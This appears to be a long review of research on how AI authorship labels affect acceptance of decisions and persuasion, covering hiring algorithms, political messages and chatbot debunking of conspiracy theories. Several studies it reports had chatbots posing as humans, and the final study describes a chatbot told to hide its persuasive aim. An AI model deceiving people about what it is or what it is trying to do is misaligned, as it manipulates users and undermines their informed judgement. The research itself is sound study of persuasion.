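Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, tested whether people prefer an impartial machine when money is at stake. Their participants, nearly all of them students, earned tokens through luck in a coin toss, effort in counting zeros and talent in solving a puzzle. The researchers put them in pairs, and each participant chose whether a person or an algorithm should divide the pair's tokens.

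The person was a stranger who received a flat fee and had no stake in the outcome. The algorithm used a survey of 506 people about what would be fair. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, about 76 per cent of those surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with that probability. Participants knew that it followed the survey, but not exactly how.

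To make bias possible, the researchers had everyone, including the human deciders, pick a favourite from two paintings, since even a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. Participants chose the algorithm in 63.25 per cent of cases when these preferences were secret and in 63.89 per cent when everyone knew them. It made no difference whether the human decider shared the participant's taste or the other player's.

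Participants noticed the risk of bias. When everyone knew the choice of painting, participants rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point lower for satisfaction and fairness on seven-point scales. But the risk did not affect whom they chose, so a wish for impartiality does not easily explain why they preferred the algorithm. An official's known prejudice might have mattered more, since it is a far stronger reason for suspicion than a shared taste in paintings.

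The algorithm may have appealed to participants because it drew on several hundred people's views of fairness, while the alternative was one stranger's view. Participants also had no chance to charm that stranger, and that chance had been part of the hiring manager's appeal. This would fit Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis, in which people preferred AI only where personal treatment seemed unnecessary.

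Participants chose the algorithm more often, but they rated a person's decisions about a quarter of a point higher for both satisfaction and fairness. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the tokens each participant gained or lost and for the algorithm's tendency to mix principles. Thirteen per cent of the algorithm's decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3 per cent of the human ones.

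Real job applicants have also chosen to be interviewed by a machine. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with 70,000 applicants, some of whom could choose between a human recruiter and an AI voice agent for their interview. Nearly four in five of these chose the AI, possibly for convenience, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Human recruiters still evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, so an applicant could choose the AI without trusting it to be impartial.

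### Discrimination without a motive

In 2018, news reports revealed that a program Amazon had developed to screen job applications discriminated against women. It marked down applications containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

In 2022, Bigman and colleagues published a series of experiments on hiring discrimination. In one, 770 people read about a company that hired almost no women because either a human-resources specialist or an algorithm had systematically rated them lower. Outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.40 out of 100 when the specialist was responsible and 61.10 when the algorithm was (*d* = 0.42). Participants also saw less prejudice in the algorithm, and this belief statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. The researchers had enlarged the sample after inconclusive initial results,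 but five further experiments, some about race or age, also found less outrage at the algorithm.

In a similar experiment, participants gave the algorithm 51 out of 100 for objectivity and the specialist 25. The score combined three questions about whether the evaluator was data-driven, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions. These questions are mostly about being impersonal, and an algorithm with no personal opinions can still mark women down, as this one did.

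People are angry about discrimination partly because they think it comes from contempt. A machine seems less capable of contempt, so its decisions provoke less anger, even when they harm women just as much. This can also protect the employer. In another experiment, 225 men considered a lawsuit that accused the company of intentional discrimination. Their support for holding it liable averaged 67 out of 100 when the specialist had given the ratings and 49 when the algorithm had.

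Bigman and colleagues do not call the weaker outrage irrational, and the law at issue in the lawsuit requires proof of intent. But an employer could benefit from that weaker outrage while it kept using a program it knew was biased.

Customers can react in a similar way to unequal prices. Researchers found that people were more tolerant of companies charging different prices by age or gender if they knew an algorithm was involved. One of the researchers explains in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers are more tolerant when algorithms drive price discrimination* (2024) that people see such pricing as "just math, not personal".

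Discrimination by an algorithm provokes more outrage when people have reason to think its makers are prejudiced. In Bigman and colleagues' experiments, participants who read that the makers had a reputation for treating women badly reported an average outrage of 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human discriminator (5.85). The average was 4.96 among participants who read that women had founded the software company and that it treated both sexes equally.

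Motive is only part of the explanation, however. When the researchers described an algorithm as thinking like a human, participants saw more prejudice in it but were no more outraged. Anger at the employer could also differ from anger at the discrimination. In one experiment, participants disliked a company's use of an algorithm before they heard of any discrimination. After they heard of it, they were about as outraged at the company as other participants were at one that had used a human.

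Knowing about AI did not make people more critical of the algorithm. Among 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, the gap in outrage was largest for those who said they knew the most about AI.

### Accepting a decision and believing a claim

A person can accept a machine's decision without believing its claims. The tenant might want an algorithm to settle her deposit dispute because it would treat her and her landlord alike, even if she doubts its account of the law. Most of these studies measured which decision-maker people preferred or how they felt about a decision, so they provide little direct evidence about whether people defer to a machine's claims.

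People might still infer a stereotype from a decision, for instance by concluding that an algorithm marks women down because they are worse engineers. Bigman and colleagues tested this in the early draft of their paper by telling participants that either an algorithm or an employee had given immigrants from Central and South America lower credit limits. Participants who read about the algorithm agreed slightly more with statements such as "immigrants can take time to learn financial responsibility" (3.02 out of 5, compared with 2.84), but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In one of the published hiring experiments, participants were equally unlikely to agree that men are better at mathematics whether an algorithm or a person had marked the women down.

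Reviewers who see an AI's recommendation before choosing a candidate are closer to deferring to it. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants read the CVs of five candidates and tended to adopt the AI's preferences, favouring white candidates when it did. Even when the AI was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations. They could have followed the AI without thinking it was neutral, since people may also follow a colleague whose judgement they respect.

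## The same political message labelled as written by AI or by a person

Unlike a hiring decision, a political message is meant to convince people of a claim. Readers have reason to be wary of its author, because people who argue for a policy usually want something from it. If an AI's apparent lack of motives makes its claims more convincing, political messages are a good place to look for the effect.

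Two teams gave people the same message and changed only the stated author. One found that an AI label made no measurable difference to readers' opinions, while the other found that it made people more receptive.

### One message, three labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, describe an experiment they ran with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a message of roughly 100 words about one of four policy questions, such as whether college athletes should receive salaries. The researchers chose questions on which few people had firm views. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write the messages and then corrected its factual errors. Each message cited evidence and quoted an expert. The one on athletes mentioned a study that put the market value of an average college football player at $178,000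 a year.

About a third of the participants read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and another third that it came from "a policy expert trained in U.S. policy". The rest received no information about its author. Everyone rated their agreement with the message's position from 0 to 100 before and after reading it.

On average, participants moved 9.74 points towards that position. Gallegos and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the averages for each label:

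| Label | Rise in agreement | Rated accuracy (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.49 | 43.93 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.75 | 45.66 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.86 | 45.61 |

After adjusting for the topic and each person's first answer, the researchers estimated that the AI label moved people 1.04 points less than the human label (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). Compared with no label, the AI label moved people 0.11 points more (from 1.73 less to 1.96 more). The results are therefore compatible with no difference or with the AI label being modestly less persuasive, and any advantage over the human expert label is probably small. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share did not differ reliably either.

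The researchers had planned the experiment to detect a difference of 3 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Two further analyses hint that the AI label made the message less persuasive. When the researchers left out people who had doubted the label, the AI's disadvantage against the human expert grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human one.

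Ninety-two per cent of the participants who saw a label believed it, but this figure includes people who had not questioned who wrote the message until the researchers asked. Some of them may have paid the label little attention, and in Sundar's account of the machine heuristic, a cue works only if the reader notices it.

Participants may still have deferred equally under every label, for instance by accepting the $178,000 figure without looking it up. If so, they may have been relying on the study behind the figure rather than on the message's author. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that messages full of facts tend to persuade people regardless of who wrote them, and that an AI label might weaken a personal or emotional appeal more. Both labels included the word "expert", so the results may not apply to a plain "AI" label.

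The AI's text had no clear advantage either. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes three surveys by another team that included Robb Willer, one of Gallegos's co-authors. Participants read messages written by an AI or by people, without being told which, and both kinds changed opinions by similar amounts. They thought the human messages persuaded through stories and personal experience, and the AI messages through logic and clearly presented facts.

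### Arguments from the other side

*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) describes four experiments with just over 2,000 people in total. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans in advance. Unlike Gallegos and colleagues, they always gave participants an argument against the position they held. Someone who favoured vaccines, for instance, would read the case against vaccination.

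In the first two experiments, participants read a message about universal healthcare. One experiment, with 457 people, attributed it to either ChatGPT or another participant. The other, with 449 people, attributed it to either ChatGPT or an expert on the topic. The average ratings of each source were as follows:

| Rating of the source | ChatGPT | Another participant | ChatGPT (second experiment) | Expert (second experiment) |
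|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4.14 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 5.06 |
| Informative | 6.16 | 5.30 | 6.35 | 5.82 |
| Intent on persuading | 5.17 | 5.59 | 5.26 | 6.54 |

Participants thought ChatGPT was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than either person. But they rated it only half a point less biased than a stranger, so they still thought it had some bias.

Participants found the expert more informative than others had found the fellow participant, but also more biased and much more intent on persuading. The comparison is loose because the ratings come from separate experiments, but it suggests that on a divisive subject a person's expertise can make readers suspect an agenda, while ChatGPT seemed knowledgeable without raising as much suspicion.

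The other two experiments used Google systems from 2023. In one, 529 people read a message about vaccination labelled as coming from the chatbot Bard or a social media influencer. In the other, 665 people read a message about gun control attributed to the language model PaLM 2 or an advocacy group. In both, people who saw the AI label said they were more receptive to the opposing view and more willing to share the message. In the vaccination experiment, they were also more interested in finding further information.

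Participants in the gun-control experiment also rated how warmly they felt towards people on the other side. The average rating was 40.52 when the message was labelled as coming from AI and 36.03 when it was labelled as coming from the advocacy group. If the two groups were the same size, the reported significance level implies a small effect (*d* ≈ 0.18). By the same calculation, the effect on receptiveness was 0.25 or more in both experiments.

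The choice of human source makes these results harder to interpret. Advocacy groups aim to change people's minds, and influencers often earn money from promoting things. Distrust of these sources, rather than trust in the AI, may therefore explain the difference in how receptive participants were. The same problem affects Sundar and Nass's early experiment, which used news editors as the human source. Attributing the message to a person with no stake in the issue would help to separate the two explanations.

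### Why people were more receptive

Lu and colleagues concluded that the AI label made people more receptive because the AI seemed less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading. They based this on data from the vaccination experiment, using mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step.

Suppose the AI label lowers ratings of bias by 1 point and, among readers who saw the same label, those who rated the source 1 point less biased were 0.4 points more receptive. The analysis multiplies the two numbers and attributes 0.4 points of the label's effect on receptiveness to perceived bias. Lu and colleagues estimated the contributions of all three perceptions together, so each estimate controlled for the other two.

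This calculation cannot prove that perceived bias changed how receptive people were. The researchers assigned the labels at random, so they can be confident that the labels changed the ratings of bias, but they did not assign the ratings themselves. A reader who found the argument persuasive may have decided afterwards that its source must be fair. An open-minded reader may also rate every source as less biased and be more receptive to every argument. Either would produce the same correlation, even if perceived bias had no influence.

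The three perceptions may also be hard to separate, since someone who thinks a source is knowledgeable may call it unbiased for that reason. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that people responded to neutrality rather than competence. A stronger test would change one belief directly, for example by telling some readers that an advocacy group trained the AI and others that an independent laboratory did. Bigman and colleagues did something similar when they varied the reputation of a hiring algorithm's makers, and other researchers have warned users about a chatbot's partisan bias.

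### Whether the two findings conflict

People can be receptive to an argument without being persuaded by it. A supporter of gun control might listen patiently to the case against it, and even pass it on to a friend, but still support gun control. Lu and colleagues say their evidence that the AI label helps change attitudes is preliminary.

In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, people in Britain and the United States became more open to other views after a counterargument that used evidence instead of emotion, or that had a respectful tone. Their core political beliefs did not change, according to Storyboard18's *AI boosts online political discourse quality, study finds, but caveats remain* (2025). Their openness also did not depend reliably on whether the counterargument came from a supporter of their own party or another. This is a reason not to assume that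 a source's apparent side matters much, although the experiment did not compare people with machines.

The readers also differed, because Gallegos and colleagues gave people a message whether or not they already agreed with it. A supporter of paying athletes has little reason to question the motives of someone who agrees. If the AI label made the message more persuasive only to opponents, the effect would be hard to see in the average. For example, if a third of the readers were opponents and the AI label moved them 2 points further than the human label did, the overall gain would be about 0.7 points, which is just within the confidence interval.

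The two findings can both be true. An AI label may make people more willing to hear an opposing argument from a source they would otherwise suspect, without making a factual message about an unfamiliar policy more convincing. But if seeming less biased had a large effect on opinions, the AI label should have made the message more persuasive than the policy expert label did in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, as long as those readers also thought the AI was less biased. The researchers did not ask them whether they thought so.

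So far, the evidence that apparent neutrality makes AI messages more persuasive is mostly about people's willingness to listen. An experiment that gave people opposing messages, labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or unlabelled, and measured their opinions before and after would come closer to settling the question.

Lu suggests in Walsh's article that platforms could use the AI label to make people less defensive about opposing views. Tormala adds that the research did not consider whether the messages were accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread.

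### When the AI label lowers ratings

Other experiments asked people to rate a message instead of measuring whether it changed their minds. In several of these, people gave the message lower ratings when it was labelled as written by AI.

Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, studied arguments about health, finance and politics with 199 people in Britain. GPT-4 wrote all the arguments, and the topics were imaginary so that nobody would already have an opinion. In the health example, a woman shows her friend Robert a post recommending a stomach medicine called Celunova. Participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely Robert was to take it. The averages for each label were:

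| Stated source | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, such as a doctor | 77 | 69 | 73 |
| Average UK citizen | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| AI trained on data from the field | 57 | 55 | 62 |
| AI | 56 | 50 | 55 |

In health, participants expected even an ordinary citizen to persuade Robert more than an AI trained on medical data. In politics, the differences between the ordinary citizen and the two AIs could have been due to chance. This fits the idea that a person's apparent motives count against them more in politics than in medicine, but only about 50 people read the message under each label, and the researchers did not test that explanation.

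The participants were also predicting someone else's reaction. A participant who would take an AI's advice herself might still expect Robert to distrust it. Her answer would then reflect her beliefs about other people's attitudes to AI, not the label's influence on her.

In *ChatGPT, is the influenza vaccination useful?*, Beckmann, Link and Bachl asked 1,029 people in Germany to rate one argument for flu vaccination. Human experts had written it, but participants saw it attributed to ChatGPT, Germany's Standing Committee on Vaccination, both or no one. On a five-point scale, people rated the argument 0.40 points weaker with ChatGPT's label than with the committee's, and 0.22 points weaker than with no label. They also thought it less correct. Adding ChatGPT to the committee's label lowered the ratings too, which suggests that people did not see the AI's involvement as a safeguard against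 human error.

In this experiment, the committee's lead over ChatGPT was smaller among people who trusted the committee less. This fits the prediction drawn from Porter's history that an impersonal source gains influence as trust in the human alternative falls. But even these people rated the argument as stronger and more correct when it had the committee's label. On average, participants trusted AI much less than they trusted the committee (2.32 against 3.62 out of 5), and about half had never used a tool such as ChatGPT. Doubts about a human source may do little to increase a machine's influence when people trust the machine even less.

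In *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), participants rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective and lower in quality when it was attributed to ChatGPT than when it was attributed to another online worker, even though that worker was not an expert. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that Ji and Zhang found a similar penalty for AI-labelled corrections of false health claims, which strong arguments partly offset.

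Sometimes the label affects only what readers think of the source. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, studied 480 American smokers, most of whom read an anti-smoking message that ChatGPT had written. Readers found the source more credible when the label named human experts and creative writers, but the label didn't change how effective they found the message, how risky they thought smoking was or whether they intended to quit. It also didn't affect whether they felt that the message was manipulative or threatened their freedom to choose, which is evidence against the idea that people always feel less pressure from a machine.

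Participants in *AI Awareness and Tobacco Policy Messaging Among US Adults* (2025) watched a video about tobacco policy. They rated the narrator lower if they had heard it was an AI, but their ratings of the message's credibility and effectiveness did not differ reliably.

### Why a lower rating need not mean less influence

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) measured ratings and opinions in the same experiment. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults saw an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with an AI icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

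The label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but did not measurably change their support for it.

A reader can think an AI-written article is slightly less reliable without changing their view of basic income, which may depend more on their values or finances. For example, if each point of perceived accuracy added a fifth of a point to support, the label would lower support by only about 0.03 points, which is too small a change for even this large experiment to detect reliably.

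A high rating also doesn't necessarily mean that a message changed anyone's mind. Someone who already strongly supports paying college athletes may think the message is excellent but have almost no room to agree with it more, while a person who had never considered the question may find it mediocre but learn enough from it to move 15 points. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people's ratings of political messages do not necessarily predict how much the messages change opinions.

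This distinction cannot explain every disagreement between the experiments. Wang and colleagues' label lowered perceived accuracy by about 4 per cent of the scale. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, the AI label lowered it by only 0.4 points out of 100 compared with no label, and the experiment would probably have detected a drop of 4 points. The word "expert" may have kept that label from lowering perceived accuracy further. The samples also differed. Gallegos and colleagues recruited from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, many of whom are familiar with AI-generated text. In the British sample, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

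Familiarity with generative AI may reduce the penalty. Wang and colleagues first told some participants what generative AI was and that news organisations increasingly used it. This reminder made the label's drop in perceived accuracy smaller, although the researchers had expected it to make the label more damaging.

### What the combined results show

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled the results of 121 randomised experiments, which had 53,977 participants in total. Overall, AI and human communicators were equally persuasive. AI was worse at changing what people intended to do, but its effects on perceptions, attitudes and behaviour did not differ reliably from those of humans.

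Much of this evidence does not isolate the effect of the label. The AI communicators included chatbots, virtual influencers, fact-checkers and AI doctors, whose messages may differ from those of their human counterparts in content as well as label. The analysis also appeared in August 2023, before most of the experiments on messages from large language models.

Later analyses of news articles come closer to measuring the effect of the label itself. Wang and Huang, in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, reviewed 30 experiments and found that people considered news slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it. Across 31 studies of news, Kim, Lee and Park found that AI labels slightly lowered the credibility of both the source and the message. The drop was larger when a person had actually written the article, so experiments that only put false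 AI labels on human writing may overstate the label's effect on AI news that is labelled correctly. Neither result shows that the label made the news less persuasive, because credibility ratings don't measure persuasion.

One result from the 2023 analysis gives more support to the machine heuristic. According to a summary by CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, AI influenced people's behaviour more than humans did when communication went one way, but not when people could reply. The university suggests that a machine label alone may trigger the heuristic, but that it matters less once people interact with the system. However, the one-way and two-way experiments also differed in their topics and technology, so the chance to reply may not explain the difference.

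## Conversations that correct false beliefs, with the chatbot presented as human

Unlike someone reading an article, someone talking to a chatbot can object and get a reply. Three teams have tested the effect of the label in such conversations by leading some people to think that the chatbot arguing with them was a person.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The tests followed a surprising result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a study of about 2,000 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the theory was true. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over three rounds. A control group chatted with the same model about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. The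 conversations averaged about eight minutes and lowered belief by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to correct such beliefs had mostly achieved little.

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the study, because Costello and colleagues had applied their screening rules inconsistently and their public data contained stray rows. They released corrected data in September, with 2,044 people in the main analysis, and the reduction was still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

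Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so some may have deferred to it because it seemed to take no side. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) explains why this was plausible. A language model seems neither Democrat nor Republican, neither urban nor rural, so a partisan has less reason to suspect it. The 2024 results gave the idea some support, since people who trusted generative AI more also changed their minds more. But the control group made small talk with an AI, so the experiment could not show whether a person making the AI's argument would have been as persuasive.

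### An "expert" who might be human

Boissin and colleagues tested this by having 955 people talk to GPT-4o for two rounds. About half defended a conspiracy theory, and the rest defended another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a humanlike style.

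Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a reliable difference. The data favoured a statistical model that ignored label and style over one that included them, by a factor of about 518,000. That factor reflects all six extra terms in the larger model, which covered label, style and their combinations, so it is weaker evidence about the label alone. If each term contributed equally, the factor would be about 9 per term, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence.

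The label was also ambiguous, since nobody told participants outright that the expert was human. In comments at the end, 45 per cent of the expert group clearly described a human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and 34 per cent wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Still, a label has a weaker average effect when many people doubt it. If a fully believed human label changed beliefs by 6 points, and between 45 and 79 per cent of the group believed it, the average difference would be about 3 to 5 points. The margin of error for the two kinds of belief was about 2.4 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a difference of about 3 points.

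More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5 per cent) than the AI group (42.7 per cent). If the people who left were the ones the "expert" had annoyed, the results from those who stayed would make the expert look more persuasive than it was. Boissin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis as if nobody who left had changed their mind, and again found no difference. The gap in dropout is too small to matter much anyway, since an extra 5 per cent of people who didn't move would lower a typical average change of 10 points by about half a point.

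A harder problem is that calling the chatbot an "expert" tells participants it is competent as well as suggesting it is human. If seeming impartial helped the AI by 3 points and seeming knowledgeable helped the expert by 3 points, the two groups would change their beliefs equally, and the experiment would find no label effect even though both perceptions mattered.

### A human with no expertise

In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel and colleagues (2025) separated the two by also presenting the chatbot as a human who was not an expert. Their 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief and talked to GPT-4o for up to five rounds. The researchers told them they were talking to ChatGPT, to an expert on the topic, or to another survey participant who disagreed with them.

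Certainty fell under all three labels, and 29 per cent of participants switched to the accurate version of the belief. The expert label reduced certainty more than the fellow-participant label did, but the ChatGPT label did not reduce it significantly more than the fellow-participant label. This result fits poorly with the neutrality explanation, because the fellow participant openly took the opposite side and had no special knowledge, and both should have given ChatGPT an advantage.

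The team also found no sign that the ChatGPT label had more effect on people who considered AI objective, or on those who considered it knowledgeable. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (2025), an article about the study, Goel concludes that the chatbot's persuasiveness did not seem to depend on any special credibility as a source.

The experiment may have missed a small advantage for the ChatGPT label. The expert did better than the fellow participant, but this doesn't show that the expert also did better than ChatGPT, whose result could lie between the two. Still, the results suggest that being presented as human was not a large disadvantage, and that a claim of expertise can help a human source. The same claim could have hidden an advantage for the AI in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, though Goel's team found little sign of one.

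### Arguing about COVID-19 with a student or a journalist

Ballot and colleagues expected the AI label to help most with health, where people might be especially reluctant to give in to another person. They recruited people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and asked them to defend a conspiracy theory about the disease. The final sample had 554 people. The chatbot was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0.

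Ballot and colleagues took several steps to make the human label believable. Participants in the human-label group read that they would be talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a backstory to explain why. The replies arrived after a delay and contained occasional spelling mistakes, and people could take part only during office hours. In both groups, a second copy of the model rewrote each reply in a more human tone, so that the messages would not differ systematically between the labels.

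Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by an average of 7.1 points when the chatbot was labelled as AI and 12.9 points when it was labelled as human. It rose by 0.8 points in a control group that chatted about the fire service. The three human identities worked about equally well, so the advantage did not depend on one particular job title. Twelve per cent of people in the AI-label group and 18 per cent in the human-label group ended below the midpoint of the scale, doubting the theory more than they believed it, but that difference could have been due to chance.

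### The 87 people who doubted the cover story

The team got that result after excluding 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human. People who doubt a cover story may also be harder to persuade, so the exclusions could have left the human group more trusting than the AI group, which kept everyone because it had no cover story to doubt.

Ballot and colleagues compared the 87 people they excluded with those they kept. The two groups did not differ reliably in age, education or initial belief. They did differ in gender, but the label effect remained when the researchers controlled for gender. The researchers acknowledge that these checks cannot rule out a difference in gullibility, which they did not measure.

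Based on a rough calculation, the exclusions probably do not explain the whole difference. The reported statistics imply that about 182 people remained in the human group after the team removed nearly a third of it. If the label had no effect and doubters were just harder to persuade, the AI group would be about two-thirds trusting people, whose confidence fell by 12.9 points, and one-third doubters. For the group's average fall to be only 7.1 points, the doubters would have had to become about 5 points more confident in the conspiracy theory, which seems unlikely.

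If the doubters did not change their minds at all, excluding them would account for about 4 points of the 6-point difference and leave less than 2 for the label. Boissin and colleagues' data make this less likely, because people in their expert group who suspected they were talking to an AI changed their beliefs about as much as those who thought they were talking to a human. However, only about a fifth of that group voiced this suspicion, so the comparison is imprecise.

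### Neutral humans and a suspect machine

Participants rated the partner labelled AI as less neutral than the one labelled human (*d* = −0.52), although both groups talked to the same model with the same instructions. In a mediation analysis, this difference accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points by which the human label was more effective. On this evidence, seeming neutral may well make a source more persuasive.

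Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded could have raised them, as in Lu and colleagues' analysis. The same doubt applies to the finding that, within the AI group, people who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic changed their minds more. One item measuring that belief was "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs", which people would be more likely to agree with after a convincing discussion with an AI.

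The human identities may also have seemed unusually fair. A student practising conversation has a reason to talk about COVID-19 other than winning the argument, and no obvious stake in vaccines. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, people thought the AI was less biased than the human sources, but those sources included an advocacy group and a social media influencer. Ballot and colleagues say they cannot tell whether they got their result because the AI seemed less neutral or because these particular humans seemed very neutral. The result might have reversed if the chatbot had been presented as a drug company's spokesperson.

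The rewriting could also have made the replies less effective when they were labeled as AI. It made them less polite and less likely to avoid conflict, which people may accept from a journalist but find odd in a chatbot. Ballot and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the difference, because Boissin and colleagues found that a humanlike style worked equally well under both labels.

### Why the results differ

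The topic is one possible explanation. Ballot and colleagues argue that people care more about who is speaking when their own health is at stake, and cite research showing that people trust medical advice less when it carries an AI label. The German experiment on flu vaccination fits this explanation, since participants rated an argument as weaker when it was attributed to ChatGPT. By contrast, the most common topic in the 2024 experiments was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which has little effect on most people's lives today.

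But beliefs about health were also harder to change, whatever the label. Goel reports that conversations reduced certainty in most of the beliefs her team studied, and that beliefs about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines were among the few exceptions. None of the three experiments could show that the label matters more for health topics, because none assigned both labels to health and non-health topics and compared the label's effect between them.

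Ballot and colleagues also suspect that attitudes to chatbots had soured by the time of their experiment, because people had experienced more of chatbots' mistakes and read more bad news about them. This could explain why participants found the AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide. However, the experiments may not have been far apart in time, and they differed in their topics, models and human labels. Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis also found that average aversion to AI had been shrinking, although it covered many kinds of AI besides chatbots. Only repeated surveys, or repeating the same experiment in later years, could show whether a change in attitudes is responsible.

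The simplest explanation is that the human label was more convincing in the COVID-19 experiment. That experiment used backstories, typing delays and spelling mistakes, then excluded participants who were not convinced they were chatting with a human. The other experiment used an ambiguous word that fewer than half of its participants clearly took to mean a human. Even if the label's true effect were the same in both experiments, the COVID-19 design would tend to find a larger one.

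None of the teams found that the AI label persuaded people more than a human label did, so the success of these conversations does not depend on people thinking they are talking to a machine. Boissin's team included all three researchers who wrote the 2024 paper, but the other two teams reached the same conclusion independently, and Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

### Taking away the facts

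If the label is not responsible, the arguments themselves are the obvious alternative. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the original conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, who talked to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Six of the eight versions were:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
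|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. In that version, the chatbot still told participants that their theory was false, but it replaced most of its evidence with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. On average, it made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

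The version without facts comes close to testing deference to an AI's bare word, because people have little to go on except their opinion of the chatbot. If they had changed their minds mainly because a neutral machine disagreed with them, this version should have worked nearly as well as the standard one. Instead, it had about a third of the effect, and some of that may not be deference, since belief also fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that discussed unrelated topics.

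However, the instructions removed sources, precise detail and logical argument as well as facts, and added stories that may have irritated people. "Content" here therefore means evidence and reasoning together. The amount of text seems to matter little, since the brief version used about half as many words and worked at least as well. Conversation was not essential either. In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for the full exchange.

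The source may still have had a smaller effect, because each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only a difference of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Across three experiments with 2,594 people, the conversations reduced belief by about 2 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. But they also worked for people with fairly low trust, who lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group.

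People persuaded by the chatbot's facts can still be deferring to the chatbot. One of its claims was that the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge, and a participant who did not look this up had to take the chatbot's word for it. The experiments did not measure how often participants accepted claims without checking them.

### When the chatbot's aim is known

An AI label can have little effect on persuasion if people already know that they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this in July 2026 with 1,500 British adults, using a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent notice that the chatbot was an AI. Even without the notice, at least 98 per cent of participants recognised that it was an AI. An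 obvious AI could therefore still change people's views on policy, although the researchers had deliberately chosen issues on which people were easy to persuade.

A third group saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and to hide that aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They also rated the conversation as more manipulative and thought of more counterarguments. The facts available to the chatbot were the same in every group, so people's beliefs about its purpose had a large effect on how they responded.

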